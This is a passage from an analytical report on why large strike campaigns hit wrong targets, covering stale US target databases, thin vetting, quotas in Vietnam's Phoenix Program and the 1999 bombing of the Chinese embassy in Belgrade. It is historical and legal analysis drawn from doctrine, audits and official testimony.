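# Target databases, vetting teams and quotas as causes of error in large-scale strike campaigns

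## How a place or a person gets onto a strike list

A strike list records the places, people and equipment that a military commander has approved for attack. A force that plans to hit hundreds or thousands of targets can't research each one from scratch, as it could with a dozen, so it has to start from the records it already holds. These records make up its target database, which contains entries on buildings, units and individuals that analysts have written over many years, often long before anyone planned the war. Staff officers develop some of the entries, check them, and pass them to the crews who carry out the strikes.

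Strike lists are sometimes wrong. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2026 a US missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike, says US intelligence still had the school on file as part of a naval base. Three explanations recur in such cases: the record was old, too few people checked it, or somebody wanted a certain number of targets. Judging between them requires some knowledge of what ordinarily happens between the record and the strike, and US practice is the best documented.

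Most of the detail is in two instructions from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the US armed services. *Target Development Standards* (2016) covers how targets are made and checked. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) covers protected places and how civilian harm is estimated. Neither was originally public; Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, reported the disclosure of the target-development text. The Joint Staff has since reissued both. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a no-strike instruction of July 2024, and Defense Daily describes an earlier reissue as classified. Outsiders therefore know the procedure as it stood about ten years ago. Its outline has probably lasted, though some deadlines or numbers may have changed.

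The wider doctrine, Joint Publication 3-60, divides targeting into a cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives; staff develop and rank targets; they work out which weapons would be effective; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and fly the mission; analysts assess the result. Wrong entries mostly get onto the target list, or get caught, in the second phase, while staff are developing targets.

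### One building, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a hostile country's army repairs its trucks in a two-storey brick workshop on the edge of a provincial town. An analyst at a US military intelligence centre spots the building on satellite imagery and opens a record on it. Seven years later the army moves out and the health ministry opens a clinic there, but nobody tells the analyst. After another seven years, US planners preparing for a possible war look for targets in the enemy army's transport system and find the workshop.

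The record has a "basic encyclopedia" number, or BE number, which identifies the site, and a suffix that identifies the building. The Joint Chiefs insist on distinguishing a site (an "installation") from a building (a "facility"), because agencies check and commanders approve individual facilities. A barracks, a fuel store and a chapel behind one fence should have three entries. The analyst also assigns a five-digit category code for the building's function, such as 43420 for medical clinics or 49610 for ordinary schools. The analyst gave the workshop a military code, which it still has.

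In the next step, target development, staff turn a record into a target that a force can strike. At the basic stage they need little more than a name, a location and a function. At the intermediate stage they add a physical description that distinguishes the building from its neighbours, an account of what happens inside, a list of the parts it cannot work without, and their sources. They must also write down what they expect the enemy to lose if the building is destroyed and how long the enemy would take to recover. Staff record all of this in an electronic target folder, copying much of it from the central database.

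Some of the required entries take little effort to complete. Staff must record any obvious risk to civilians before the folder can move on, but "none identified at this time" is an acceptable entry. If an analyst does not choose a confidence level for an entry, the software fills in "Truth Cannot Be Judged". Each remark has a "date of last information", which the Joint Chiefs define as the date on which somebody created or revised the remark. An analyst who only edits the wording of a fourteen-year-old observation could therefore give it a new date.

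After an independent quality review inside the command, the workshop becomes a candidate target and goes to vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind it is accurate. The command sends the folder to four agencies: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery. Each votes on whether the building does what the folder describes. It can concur, concur with comments, refuse to concur, or abstain, and it is supposed to abstain if it has no intelligence of its own on the place. If an agency never answers, staff must not record that as an abstention and must tell the officer who approves the target.

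This step is the best chance of saving the clinic, because an imagery analyst who looks at a recent photograph might see ambulances where there used to be trucks. It could still fail, because the vetting rules set no minimum number of concurring votes. For an obscure provincial workshop, three abstentions and one concurring vote based on the old report would be unsurprising.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the agencies have "a limited capacity to vet targets". They therefore ask commands to send about 20 targets at a time and allow ten working days, though a command with a pressing reason can ask for answers within 48 hours. At 20 per session, a list of 1,000 targets needs 50 sessions. Run one after another, those would take 500 working days, or about two years, at the routine pace and 100 days at the expedited pace. Agencies can presumably run some sessions at the same time,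 and a command that builds a target bank (a stock of targets prepared before anyone needs them) can spread the work over years of peace. A command that adds several hundred targets in the last weeks before a war has to rush the agencies' vetting or skip it.

In the next step, validation, operations officers and a lawyer check that striking the target would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. This check happens twice, first to validate the target for planning and again, closer to the strike, to validate it for attack. The lawyer works from the folder. A truck workshop in use by an enemy army is a lawful target, so a competent lawyer with this folder would approve it. Just Security makes the same point about Minab, that a legal review that starts from an outdated classification will not expose the error.

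### The no-strike list and the estimate of harm

Each regional command keeps a no-strike list, separate from its target lists, of protected places that its forces must not attack. These places fall into two categories, the more sensitive of which includes hospitals and clinics, schools, embassies, places of worship, refugee camps and dams. Homes, markets and most public utilities are in the less sensitive category. Whenever any list changes, staff must check whether any place appears on both the no-strike list and a target list.

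The Joint Chiefs of Staff have staff begin compiling the no-strike list by querying the central database for protected category codes. This query misses the clinic because its building is coded as a truck workshop. Since the target list relies on the same mistaken entry, the no-strike list is not the independent check it appears to be, and comparing the two lists finds no conflict unless somebody has opened a second record for the clinic.

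DIA's medical intelligence centre, whose job includes locating health facilities, might still have recorded the clinic on its own. Commands may also add a place to the no-strike list before verifying it, so a timely report from a diplomat or aid worker could save the clinic. If the building stood on a military base, staff would have to treat the clinic as protected until they had confirmed otherwise, though this rule helps only once someone has noticed that the clinic exists.

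Then an analyst estimates the harm to civilians. The method has five levels, from an initial look at the target's surroundings to a forecast of casualties, and the analyst works through five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are protected people or objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would a different weapon or angle spare them? How many civilians would the strike probably kill or injure? Is that harm excessive relative to the military gain, and does someone more senior have to make the decision?

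At this stage, an analyst looks at a recent image. Commands should use imagery no more than 90 days old for the estimate, or 180 days with a waiver if nothing suggests that the surroundings have changed. A footnote adds that this does not oblige anyone to refresh the database. In the 2015 edition, the Joint Chiefs reworded the question about identification to make clear that it is not primarily this analyst's responsibility. The analyst's job is to study the target's surroundings, and the qualifying course lasts five days under the 2026 syllabus. An alert analyst might still ask why mothers are queuing outside a building listed as a truck workshop. If the building is now a clinic and nobody asks, the estimate covers the people around it but leaves out the patients inside.

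Subordinate commands nominate targets, a board merges and ranks the nominations, and the commander approves the result. Specialists then choose a weapon and measure an aimpoint in three dimensions. The weapon can hit that point exactly even if the target folder misidentifies what is there. Other analysts assess the damage afterwards, and if they rely on the same folder, they may repeat its error, for example by recording a truck workshop as destroyed when the building was something else. The Joint Chiefs list skewed damage assessment among the consequences of poor target development.

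People go through much the same process. US doctrine lists individuals as one of five kinds of target, alongside facilities, equipment, organisations and "virtual" entities such as websites, and each person has an identifying number, as a building does. A person's description relies on distinguishing details and habits of movement. People change jobs, phones and addresses faster than buildings change use, so their records presumably go out of date sooner. Even in the Joint Chiefs' sample entry for removing someone from a list, which is clearly made up, staff remove the man eight weeks after his death.

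### Which steps a commander can skip

| Step | How binding it is |
| --- | --- |
| Basic and intermediate development | Compulsory before vetting, except for units, people and equipment that are plainly military |
| Independent quality review | Compulsory |
| Vetting by the intelligence agencies | Optional, though the Joint Chiefs advise against skipping it |
| Validation | Compulsory, but the commander can delegate it to a general or admiral and adapt the process |
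| Comparison with the no-strike list | Compulsory, for planned and short-notice strikes alike |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Compulsory for places, not for individuals |
| Imagery less than 90 days old | Expected; extendable to 180 days |
| A limit on the age of the intelligence | Compulsory to have one, but each command chooses its own |

Vetting is the only step at which outsiders check whether the record is true, and the only one a commander may skip. "Commanders may choose to forgo vetting", the Joint Chiefs of Staff write, but they warn that this may significantly raise the risk. They also accept that in a crisis forces may attack targets that have been neither fully developed nor vetted. In that case the force should at least keep and consult a standing list of sensitive places. The full sequence applies to planned strikes, on targets that staff chose and prepared in advance. Before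 a short-notice strike, staff must still check the target against the no-strike list and, where necessary, estimate the harm to civilians, but they have less time to do either.

The age limit is the main defence against old records. Once the intelligence behind a target passes the command's cut-off date, staff should take the target off the list and send it back through vetting and validation. In theory, this rule would have sent the workshop back for review, probably more than once. How well it works depends on the length of the limit, for which the 2016 text gives no maximum, and on whether an "update" means checking the building or only its file. Before the cut-off date, staff repeat the vetting only if they have observed a significant change in what the target does, so a change that nobody observes does not lead to a new review. Commands should also review the target lists attached to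 their war plans at least every three years.

### The database and its replacement

For most of this period the central database has been the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which DIA manages. Only analysts at designated offices, called "responsible producers", can create, change or delete the controlled records in their own subject. Others can keep their own records in a separate part of the database, or send the responsible office a nomination or a change request. A targeting officer who notices that the workshop's record looks wrong should file a change request, and somebody at another organisation then has to find time to act on it.

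*Defense Intelligence* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, examined MIDB and its planned successor. MIDB was then more than 20 years old, and hundreds of planning, intelligence and operations systems drew on it. People had to update its records largely by hand, it could not use machine learning, and it lacked the capacity for all the information that forces wanted. DIA planned to keep it running during the changeover without paying for any major upgrade, so for several years US forces would depend on a database that DIA had already judged inadequate. The report is good evidence that the system was slow and manual, but it can't be used to estimate an error rate, because GAO's auditors looked at the replacement programme and did not test how many records were out of date.

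The successor is the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS, which DIA began developing in 2018. (MARS is separate from the Maven Smart System, the software that US staffs use to sift and display target data.) DIA wants MARS to take in far more data, including public sources, and to automate much of the updating. Users helped draw up more than 900 requirements, including a way to see how activity at a facility varies over time, so that analysts know what is normal there. Such a tool might flag a truck workshop that had stopped receiving trucks.

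GAO also found a new risk. Only certain offices may change certain records in MIDB, but DIA intended to let anyone in the defence intelligence agencies add or update records in MARS. Both corrections and mistakes would then enter the database faster, and GAO found it unclear how DIA would promptly check the quality of the new records. GAO also judged that the technology for automating the work in a way analysts could understand and trust was immature. Its one formal recommendation was narrower: that DIA prepare a proper plan for consulting the organisations that would use MARS. GAO marked the recommendation as implemented after DIA issued one in June 2021.

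Katherine Bukolt, the programme's chief, expected MARS to reach full operational capability in early 2026 and MIDB to retire once it did, according to Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*. That forecast does not establish which system held the records behind any given strike that spring. MARS also has to take in the legacy data, and transferring a record without examining it does not correct any errors in it.

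### The legal duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are neither civilians nor civilian objects. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Just Security treats Article 57 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. US doctrine also accepts much of the article's substance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the law of war requires all feasible precautions to ensure that forces target only legitimate military objects.

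The disagreement is over how an honest mistake affects the legality of an attack. On the stricter reading, the target must actually be a military objective, and a clinic is not one, whatever the planners believed. The US approach adds a good-faith test, under which an attack meets the obligation if the attackers reasonably believed, on the information they had, that the target was lawful. The dispute is then about whether their belief was reasonable and how hard they looked. Under a separate rule in the protocol, a place normally used for civilian purposes counts as civilian in case of doubt. This rule gives little help with old records, because the planners in the example trust their file and so have no doubt.

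The duty to verify targets extends only to what is "feasible," a term open to interpretation. The Joint Chiefs define it as what is practically possible given the information reasonably available at the time and all the circumstances, including military ones. Some allowance for circumstances is unavoidable, because a crew under fire cannot check a target as thoroughly as a planning cell with a year to work. But a force decides for itself how many analysts to employ and how fast to strike, so on a generous reading it could reduce its duty to verify by understaffing the work. Just Security argues against that reading for fixed sites that attackers can easily observe, where it says the standard requires at least reasonably current data.

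### Three suspected causes

Wrongful targeting means an attack on a person or place that did not match the attacker's records, as in the strike on the clinic. Suppose instead that the army had never left the workshop, that the clinic stood next door, and that planners knew this, estimated eight civilian deaths and went ahead. That strike might be lawful or criminal, depending on whether the harm was proportionate to the military gain, but the list was right and better records would not have changed the outcome. If the army still uses the workshop but nobody has recorded the clinic beside it, the strike is harder to classify. It is not wrongful targeting in the strict sense, because the target was correct, but the incomplete database contributed to the patients' deaths.

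A stale record is an entry that was once right, or that nobody ever checked, and that no longer matches the place or person it describes. Outside investigators can often identify one by comparing the date a building changed use with the date it was struck. A stale record cannot fully explain any strike, because a large database will always contain some and the procedure exists partly to catch them.

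Thin review means that a target's record gets too little checking before a strike. The useful measure is review capacity, which is the staff time available for checking divided by the number of targets. Ten analysts working eight-hour days have four hours for each target if there are 20 a day, and twelve minutes if there are 400. Capacity can fall because someone cuts the staff or lengthens the list, and when both happen at once, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

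A numerical goal is a number of targets, strikes, kills or arrests that staff are ordered or expected to reach. It is a quota when a superior sets the number explicitly. Tempo is the rate at which staff must approve or strike targets, whether or not anyone has set a number. Quotas and tempo are easy to confuse because both produce long days and large totals, but a high strike count is evidence only of tempo. Showing that a quota existed requires an order, a reporting form that states the required number, or testimony from people who had to meet it.

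Tempo and quotas also affect staff differently. If tempo is the only pressure, an officer who has twelve minutes to review a workshop and has doubts about it can save time by setting it aside. Under a quota, the officer then has to find another target to replace it before the day ends.

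## The Phoenix Program in Vietnam, 1967 to 1972: monthly quotas for a list of people

During the Vietnam War, South Vietnamese police and intelligence officers had to meet similar monthly quotas, but for people instead of buildings. They worked in the Phoenix Program (Phung Hoang in Vietnamese), a network of US and South Vietnamese offices that compiled files on suspected members of the Viet Cong's civilian organisation in order to capture them, kill them or win them over. Phoenix was a campaign of arrests, raids and ambushes, but this report includes it alongside the air campaigns because its quotas and files are unusually well documented for a secret targeting programme.

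The Viet Cong were the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. Their civilian side, which the Americans called the Viet Cong infrastructure, collected taxes, recruited fighters, spread propaganda and governed villages. According to *The Phoenix with an Eagle's Wings* (Rowley, 2017), the best estimates in 1967 were that it had 80,000 to 150,000 members. Many of them lived among other villagers and carried valid government identity cards, so soldiers could not pick them out by sight.

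### Who got a file

Most of the work happened in district centres, each under the district chief. *Phung Hoang/Phoenix Program In Vietnam* (1969), an Army fact sheet for the Senate held in CIA files, describes centres that kept name indexes, dossiers and area files. About 450 US military advisers worked on the programme, 262 of them in districts and cities. Phoenix had no forces of its own, so police, militia and special units made the arrests and did the fighting.

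Douglass (2015), in *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*, found from archival records that a typical centre's staff included village and hamlet chiefs, police chiefs and militia leaders. A suspect's neighbours could therefore put a name forward, and so could informers, some of whom were paid. The centres had blacklists, some US Army units kept card files, and local chiefs often had their own informers and records, so there was no single list.

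Before signing an arrest order, an official, usually the province chief, needed at least three reports from different agencies, according to the CIA's *Everything Senators Might Want to Know About Phoenix* (1973). The agency prepared this briefing for William Colby, who had overseen the American side of the programme, ahead of his Senate confirmation hearing. The rule resembles the vote by intelligence agencies in modern US vetting. But officers could also arrest someone without a warrant and get one afterwards, and a patrol needed no dossier on a person it shot in an ambush. Three reports might also all come from one informer who had talked to three agencies, though how often this happened is unknown.

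In 1969 the Pentagon's research agency began building a national computer system for the files. Clerks in districts and provinces copied dossiers and reports onto standard worksheets, and the national police transferred the data to punch cards and then magnetic tape. The computer only stored and sorted names that people had supplied, unlike the software later used in Gaza, which proposed names. The surviving database covers July 1970 to December 1972 and holds up to 45 facts on each of 73,712 people.

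Douglass used old coding instructions and the pattern of blank fields to work out that the database mixes two kinds of record. Clerks opened about a third of the records while the suspect was still at large, and the other 48,074 only after the person had died, been caught or changed sides. Most of the records were therefore opened too late for anyone to use them to find the people they described.

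To Van Xiem, a party official from North Vietnam who had worked in the South since 1966, was one of these late entries. He was not on any blacklist when he gave himself up in March 1971. Four days later, clerks entered him in the database as a success for the programme. Interrogators later obtained details of 52 other people from him.

### The quota

Phoenix staff counted a death, a capture or a defection as a "neutralisation". The national goal for 1969 was 1,800 neutralisations a month, according to the CIA's *Comments on the 6 October 1969 Paper Entitled "The Phoenix Program"* (1969), an internal reply to a critic. Each area's goal depended on the estimated strength of the Viet Cong there, local security and the capabilities of government forces. An even split would have been about 41 a month for each of the 44 provinces, or about eight for each of the 228 districts with a Phoenix committee.

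In its 1973 briefing for Colby, the CIA called these goals quotas and attributed them to the South Vietnamese, who wanted "a real push against the infrastructure". This account may be incomplete, since the briefing was meant to get an American official through a hearing. Rowley, who defends the programme, finds that US advisers were in many instances the main influence on what it did.

The CIA's 1969 reply was frank about how the number came about. Planners took what the forces could already do and added a margin as an incentive. By the end of August, the agency wrote, the programme had neutralised 12,156 people, or 84 per cent of the goal. The monthly figures attached to the same reply add up to 13,333, which would be 93 per cent. The year ended at about 90 per cent of the goal, by the totals that the CIA gave Colby:

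| Year | Defected | Captured | Killed | Total | Killed, as share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1968 | 2,229 | 11,288 | 2,259 | 15,776 | 14% |
| 1969 | 4,832 | 8,515 | 6,187 | 19,534 | 32% |
| 1970 | 7,745 | 6,405 | 8,191 | 22,341 | 37% |
| 1971 | 5,621 | 5,012 | 7,057 | 17,690 | 40% |
| 1972 | 1,586 | 2,138 | 2,675 | 6,399 | 42% |
| All years | 22,013 | 33,358 | 26,369 | 81,740 | 32% |

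From 1970 the "captured" column includes only people sentenced to at least a year. The figures are less exact than they look, and the two allied governments disagreed even on the number killed. Research notes at Montclair State University give an American count of 20,857 killed from January 1968 to May 1971 and a South Vietnamese count of 40,994 for a slightly shorter period.

### Meeting the number

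The easiest way to reach a monthly total was to count minor figures. In 1968 about 85 per cent of the people neutralised had worked at hamlet or village level. In the later database, about half of those neutralised held voluntary or support positions, and only about a fifth were full party members. The CIA replied to its critic that any political organisation has more followers than leaders, and Douglass allows that these shares may simply match the make-up of the Viet Cong. So the low ranks alone don't prove that the quota distorted the work. But the programme's managers also set separate goals for senior figures, so that a district could not fill its whole quota with junior ones. This is better evidence, because it suggests that the managers had seen or expected the problem.

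Staff also counted people who had died in ordinary fighting. If a patrol fought a group of guerrillas and someone later identified one of the dead as a village tax collector, the local centre could report a neutralisation even though nobody had been looking for that person. Douglass finds a distinct group of such operations, in which conventional forces found suspects without the centres' involvement and reported them afterwards. The CIA's *Assessment of the PHOENIX Program* (1968) had already attributed the Viet Cong's losses partly to combat.

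The CIA did not regard this as cheating. It argued that Phoenix was there to coordinate other forces and keep a ledger of the enemy organisation, so the cause of a loss, even "natural death", did not matter much in Washington. Counting every loss is a reasonable way to estimate how many members the Viet Cong had left. But the same total was also used to measure each district against its quota, and for that purpose the cause matters a great deal, because a battle nearby could make a district look successful.

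The third shortcut was to arrest people on an accusation alone. Citizendium's *Phoenix Program*, an online encyclopedia entry that cites the historians Dale Andrade and James Willbanks, describes quotas that encouraged people to denounce personal enemies, some of whom spent long periods in jail before they were cleared. Vietnam Veterans Against the War makes a similar charge against corrupt village officials. Neither source gives a number of cases. The incentive is clear, though, because a false accusation settled the informer's grudge and helped the district chief meet his monthly quota.

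Maxey (2018), in *The Phoenix Program*, retells an account in which soldiers put a sandbag with eyeholes over a villager's head and led the villager through the hamlet on a wire. The villager was supposed to signal the suspect's house with a shake of the head. After dark, men came back and shot whoever opened the door. If the account is accurate, they relied on one frightened witness to identify the house and shot a person nobody had identified. Defenders of the programme regard much testimony of this kind as exaggerated, and a single story can't show how common the practice was.

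The database has a field for whether three sources, or one irrefutable source, had confirmed a suspect, which might have shown how good the evidence usually was. The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher used this field in 2007 and found that confirmed suspects were much less likely to be neutralised than unconfirmed ones. Douglass traced the result to a conversion error. When archivists or programmers moved the files to a modern format, blanks in the field became "No", so all 48,074 records that clerks had opened after a suspect was neutralised appeared to be unconfirmed. With the error removed, the data do not allow the comparison. The database also lists the source of identification, which for about two-fifths of the dead was an agent or informer. It does not record whether anyone else had corroborated the informer.

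### How many of the dead had been targets

Thomas Thayer, a Defense Department analyst, counted 616 suspects whom Phoenix forces had specifically targeted and then killed between January 1970 and March 1971, according to the Montclair State University notes. The CIA's yearly totals imply roughly 10,000 deaths in those fifteen months, so Thayer's figure is about 6 per cent of the total. The same notes report that CORDS, the US organisation that supervised the advisers, attributed 12.4 per cent of deaths to Phoenix operations. The CORDS figure covers a longer period and counts deaths whether or not the unit had targeted the person killed.

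The surviving database gives a much higher share. Douglass's breakdown implies that clerks marked about 5,400 of some 15,500 dead, or 35 per cent, as a "specific target". The gap probably comes mostly from different definitions. Thayer counted only killings by Phoenix forces, while the database covers targeted killings by any force, and two local militias and the Special Police together accounted for two-thirds of all killings and captures. The two counts also cover periods that only partly overlap. The 35 per cent may itself be too high, because whoever filled in the worksheet decided whether the dead person had been a specific target, and that was a flattering claim to make.

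On either figure, units had not set out to find most of the people whom Phoenix counted as killed. About 40 per cent of the dead in the database had not been on a blacklist either. The centres claimed to have directed the operation in about a fifth of the deaths and to have supplied information in roughly another three-fifths. That information could have led to the deaths of people no unit was looking for if it concerned a trail or a meeting place rather than a particular person. A centre that wanted credit could also have defined its information loosely.

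### Repairs to the count

The programme's managers knew that the total was unreliable, and they changed the rules several times. They divided suspects into category A for leaders, B for other members and C for followers. Category C, which included ordinary guerrillas and people who paid taxes to the Viet Cong or ran errands for them, did not count towards the total. In February 1969 the two governments applied stricter criteria for identifying members. The monthly total fell from 2,393 in January to 1,230 in February, but had risen to 1,839 by August.

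Captures fell from 1,483 to 624 and had recovered only to 783 by August, whereas killings that month were slightly above their January level. This would make sense if the new criteria had excluded many of the minor people whom soldiers picked up in sweeps, though captures that winter had been unusually high. The share of people from district level and above rose from 15 per cent in February to 23 per cent in August. The share was about the same in the 1970 to 1972 data, so the separate goals for senior figures brought no lasting further improvement.

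The rule on sentences had a larger effect. From 1970, a captive counted only once sentenced to at least a year. Before that, a released suspect could presumably be caught and counted again. South Vietnam was short of prison space, and in 1969 the CIA called the return of "neutralised" people to their old areas a serious problem. The database lists 22,215 captives from July 1970 onwards, while the CIA's official figures for the same months come to about 10,400, assuming half of the 1970 total fell in the second half of the year. The two sources are much closer on deaths and defections, so the rule probably removed more than half of all captures from the official count.

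The quota also favoured killing suspects over capturing them. A dead suspect counted at once, but a captive counted only if a provincial committee or a military court imposed a long enough sentence. The average sentence under administrative detention, the usual procedure, was nine to twelve months, so many detainees would have added nothing to the quota. This worked against the programme's policy of taking people alive for questioning. "You can't get information out of a dead man," said one American adviser quoted in *CIA's Phoenix Program Flies Again* (2009).

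Killings rose by about a third in 1970, but the sentencing rule may not have caused the increase. Killings had nearly tripled in 1969, before the rule existed, and many of the deaths happened in firefights, where the rule would not have influenced anyone's decisions. The share of people recorded as killed also rose partly because the rule removed captives from the total.

### Critics and defenders

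The writer Douglas Valentine argues that Phoenix aimed to terrorise the population into accepting the government, and the historian Alfred McCoy calls it a "murderous covert operation". Both hold that it did the Viet Cong little serious damage. Mark Moyar, who wrote a history of the programme, considers the allegations of abuse commonly unfounded or inaccurate, though Rowley finds him more doubtful about its effectiveness. Rowley defends both the programme's conduct and its effectiveness, at least up to 1971. According to Maxey, who sides with the critics, Andrade also concludes that much of the criticism is false.

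The statistics support the defenders on one point, that "assassination programme" is a poor description of the whole. Killings made up about a third of the recorded results, and most of the dead had not been individually targeted. But Moyar himself argues, in a passage quoted in *Vietnam's Kill-Capture Raids* (2011), that the CIA probably understated how many people were killed or captured, to avoid bad publicity. He also quotes an adviser to the Provincial Reconnaissance Units, the CIA-funded teams that hunted suspects, who said it was very hard to keep captures above kills.

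Fair evidence suggests that the programme hurt the Viet Cong. Stanley Karnow interviewed former enemies and found that they had deeply feared it, and Gabriel Kolko, a critic of US policy, judged it more effective than its planners had expected. The Foreign Service Journal (2015) reports that, after the war, North Vietnamese comments gave Phoenix considerable credit for driving local officials into Cambodia. According to *Hybrid Warfare in Vietnam*, the allies had defeated the insurgency by the spring of 1972, but conventional fighting also contributed, and the Viet Cong had suffered badly in their own Tet offensive of 1968. RAND's *The Phoenix Program and Contemporary Counterinsurgency* (2009), by William Rosenau and Austin Long, credits Phoenix with a positive contribution but finds that it did the United States substantial political harm.

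None of this shows how many of the 81,740 people really belonged to the Viet Cong's organisation. HistoryNet says some certainly did not, but no one has produced an error rate. If every entry had been a different, genuine member, Phoenix would have removed between half and all of the organisation's 1967 membership. Yet the CIA told Colby that captured documents and defectors described the organisation's essential leadership as relatively intact. New recruits and repeat arrests must account for some of the difference, and people who had never been members probably account for some of the rest.

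## Belgrade, 1999: the Chinese embassy and the databases that had not recorded its move

On the night of 7 May 1999, a US B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's 78-day air war against Yugoslavia, which aimed to stop the abuse of ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. The crew's orders described the target as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The bombing killed three people and injured 27, according to *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000), a report by the research service of the US Congress. Unlike the doubtful entries in the Phoenix files, this was a single error, and two senior officials publicly explained it to Congress eleven weeks later.

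The fullest accounts are two statements made at a House intelligence committee hearing on 22 July 1999: *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, by George Tenet (1999), head of the CIA, and *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, by John Hamre (1999), deputy secretary of defense. Both men had an interest in presenting the bombing as an honest mistake, but they also admitted much that embarrassed their own organisations.

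### From a street address to coordinates

In March 1999 CIA officers began to consider the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the Yugoslav forces, as a possible target. They had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade. A satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates, so in mid-April an officer tried to find the address on two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None showed the directorate, and none had the Chinese embassy in the right place. The 1997 map showed an unnamed building on the embassy's new site, two unnamed intelligence officials told reporters in the *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999).

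The officer then used "intersection" and "resection", which soldiers learn for navigating with a map and compass. In intersection, a soldier takes compass bearings to a distant object, such as a radio mast, from two known hilltops and draws both lines on the map. The mast is where the lines cross. In resection, a lost soldier takes bearings to two known landmarks and draws the lines back from them to find his own position. A compass error of one degree shifts a line by almost 90 metres at five kilometres, which doesn't matter much when navigating to a hill.

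The CIA officer could not take bearings and had to work from addresses. In April 2000 Steven Lee Myers reported in a long New York Times inquiry, which the media watch group FAIR summarised in detail, that the officer had extrapolated from known addresses on parallel streets. This method assumes that number 10 on one street is level with number 10 on the next, which is reliable only if the numbering on both streets starts level and rises at the same rate. The 1997 map had no street numbers to check this against. "To target based on that is incomprehensible," an official told Myers.

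Tenet said the method was acceptable for finding a general location but unfit for aerial targeting. The building the officer had picked was the Chinese embassy, and the arms agency was about 300 metres away.

### What the reviewers checked

CIA staff held three meetings on the nomination. CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), a list of questions from the board that later considered penalties, suggests that one was on 16 April. Nobody at any of the meetings explained, or asked, how the officer had located the building. Tenet said the officer's estimate "took on the mantle of fact". The agency had no written procedure for nominating targets, because it had never put together a complete target package by itself. Staff had discussed a formal process but never set one up. Tenet said that he would have approved the package too, assuming that people below him had already asked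 the obvious questions.

The package that left the CIA contained no warning that the location was an estimate. The agency sent it to the Pentagon and, for information, to its own representative at US European Command, the headquarters responsible for American forces in the region. Hamre, answering questions beside Tenet, said that Washington did not carry out the review it should have. What looked like a finished package then came forward from Europe, and people took it at face value. This may be partly because, according to Myers, the officer had downloaded a targeting form from a Pentagon computer and filled it in himself, which made the proposal look further advanced than it was.

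Staff at European Command and the Joint Staff checked the coordinates on the target sheet against a database entry by an analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA, now the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency). Tenet called this check circular. The coordinates matched because both sources repeated the officer's original mistake. The check would have caught a typing error, but it barely raised the odds that the building was the right one, as a calculation later in this report shows.

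Staff also ran the coordinates through several databases to see whether an embassy, hospital, school or place of worship stood nearby. Every database still listed the Chinese embassy at the site it had left in 1996, about four miles away. The planners found a sports facility close to the target, and Hamre said this was one reason they attacked at midnight, when the facility would be empty.

The officer's bad estimate, not the outdated record, therefore put the embassy on the target list. The outdated record disabled a check that could have caught the error. Tenet went further and said the misidentification would not have occurred if the databases had been correct. That is too strong, because correct databases could have helped only if the wrong building was one that somebody had marked as protected. If the officer had picked an ordinary office block instead, a perfect list of embassies would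 not have revealed the error. A reporter raised much the same objection at the Pentagon's May briefing.

Officials disagreed about whether satellite images should have revealed that the building was an embassy. Tenet said that the images showed no flags, seals or clear markings. The *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* described a block of five or six storeys beside a lower building that looked more like a warehouse. Officials at the briefing said that a fence proved nothing because plenty of Yugoslav targets had fences. But a senior intelligence official told Myers that any imagery expert should have seen that the building did not remotely resemble a warehouse or a Serbian government office. An analyst whose paperwork already identified the building as a headquarters may not have been looking for signs that it was something else.

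Before approving the target, senior officers asked whether it was legitimate, how its loss would hurt the Yugoslav war effort and how to limit the harm around it. They did not ask whether it was in the right place because, as Hamre explained, they normally assumed that somebody had already located it properly. In the terms of later US doctrine, they validated a target that nobody had really vetted. America's allies were no better placed to notice the error. France's chief of defence staff, General Jean-Pierre Kelche, told Myers that he had not objected because he had heard that the building was an arms storage facility, although the CIA did not think it was one.

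Hamre believed that senior officers would have questioned the location if they had seen the method named in the folder. They might have, but the people at the CIA's three meetings could also have asked about the method. He also told the committee that the system had worked for 99.9 per cent of targets, meaning one mislocated target in about 900. This figure is too generous, because the Pentagon had not yet established the cause of 14 of the 30 known incidents of unintended damage. Many of the 900 targets were also much easier to identify than an office in a city, such as the oil refineries and railway yards that Hamre gave as examples. The mislocated target was the only one the CIA nominated during the war.

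### The officer who telephoned Naples

One intelligence officer at the CIA suspected that the location was wrong, although his job had nothing to do with choosing targets. He heard about the nomination by chance and remembered seeing information some years earlier that put the arms agency a block away. On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned the officer responsible for the target at the military headquarters in Naples and said that he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that supported his doubts, but he left for a training course on 6 and 7 May without passing it on. Tenet said that the CIA officer did not know then that the building was on the target list.

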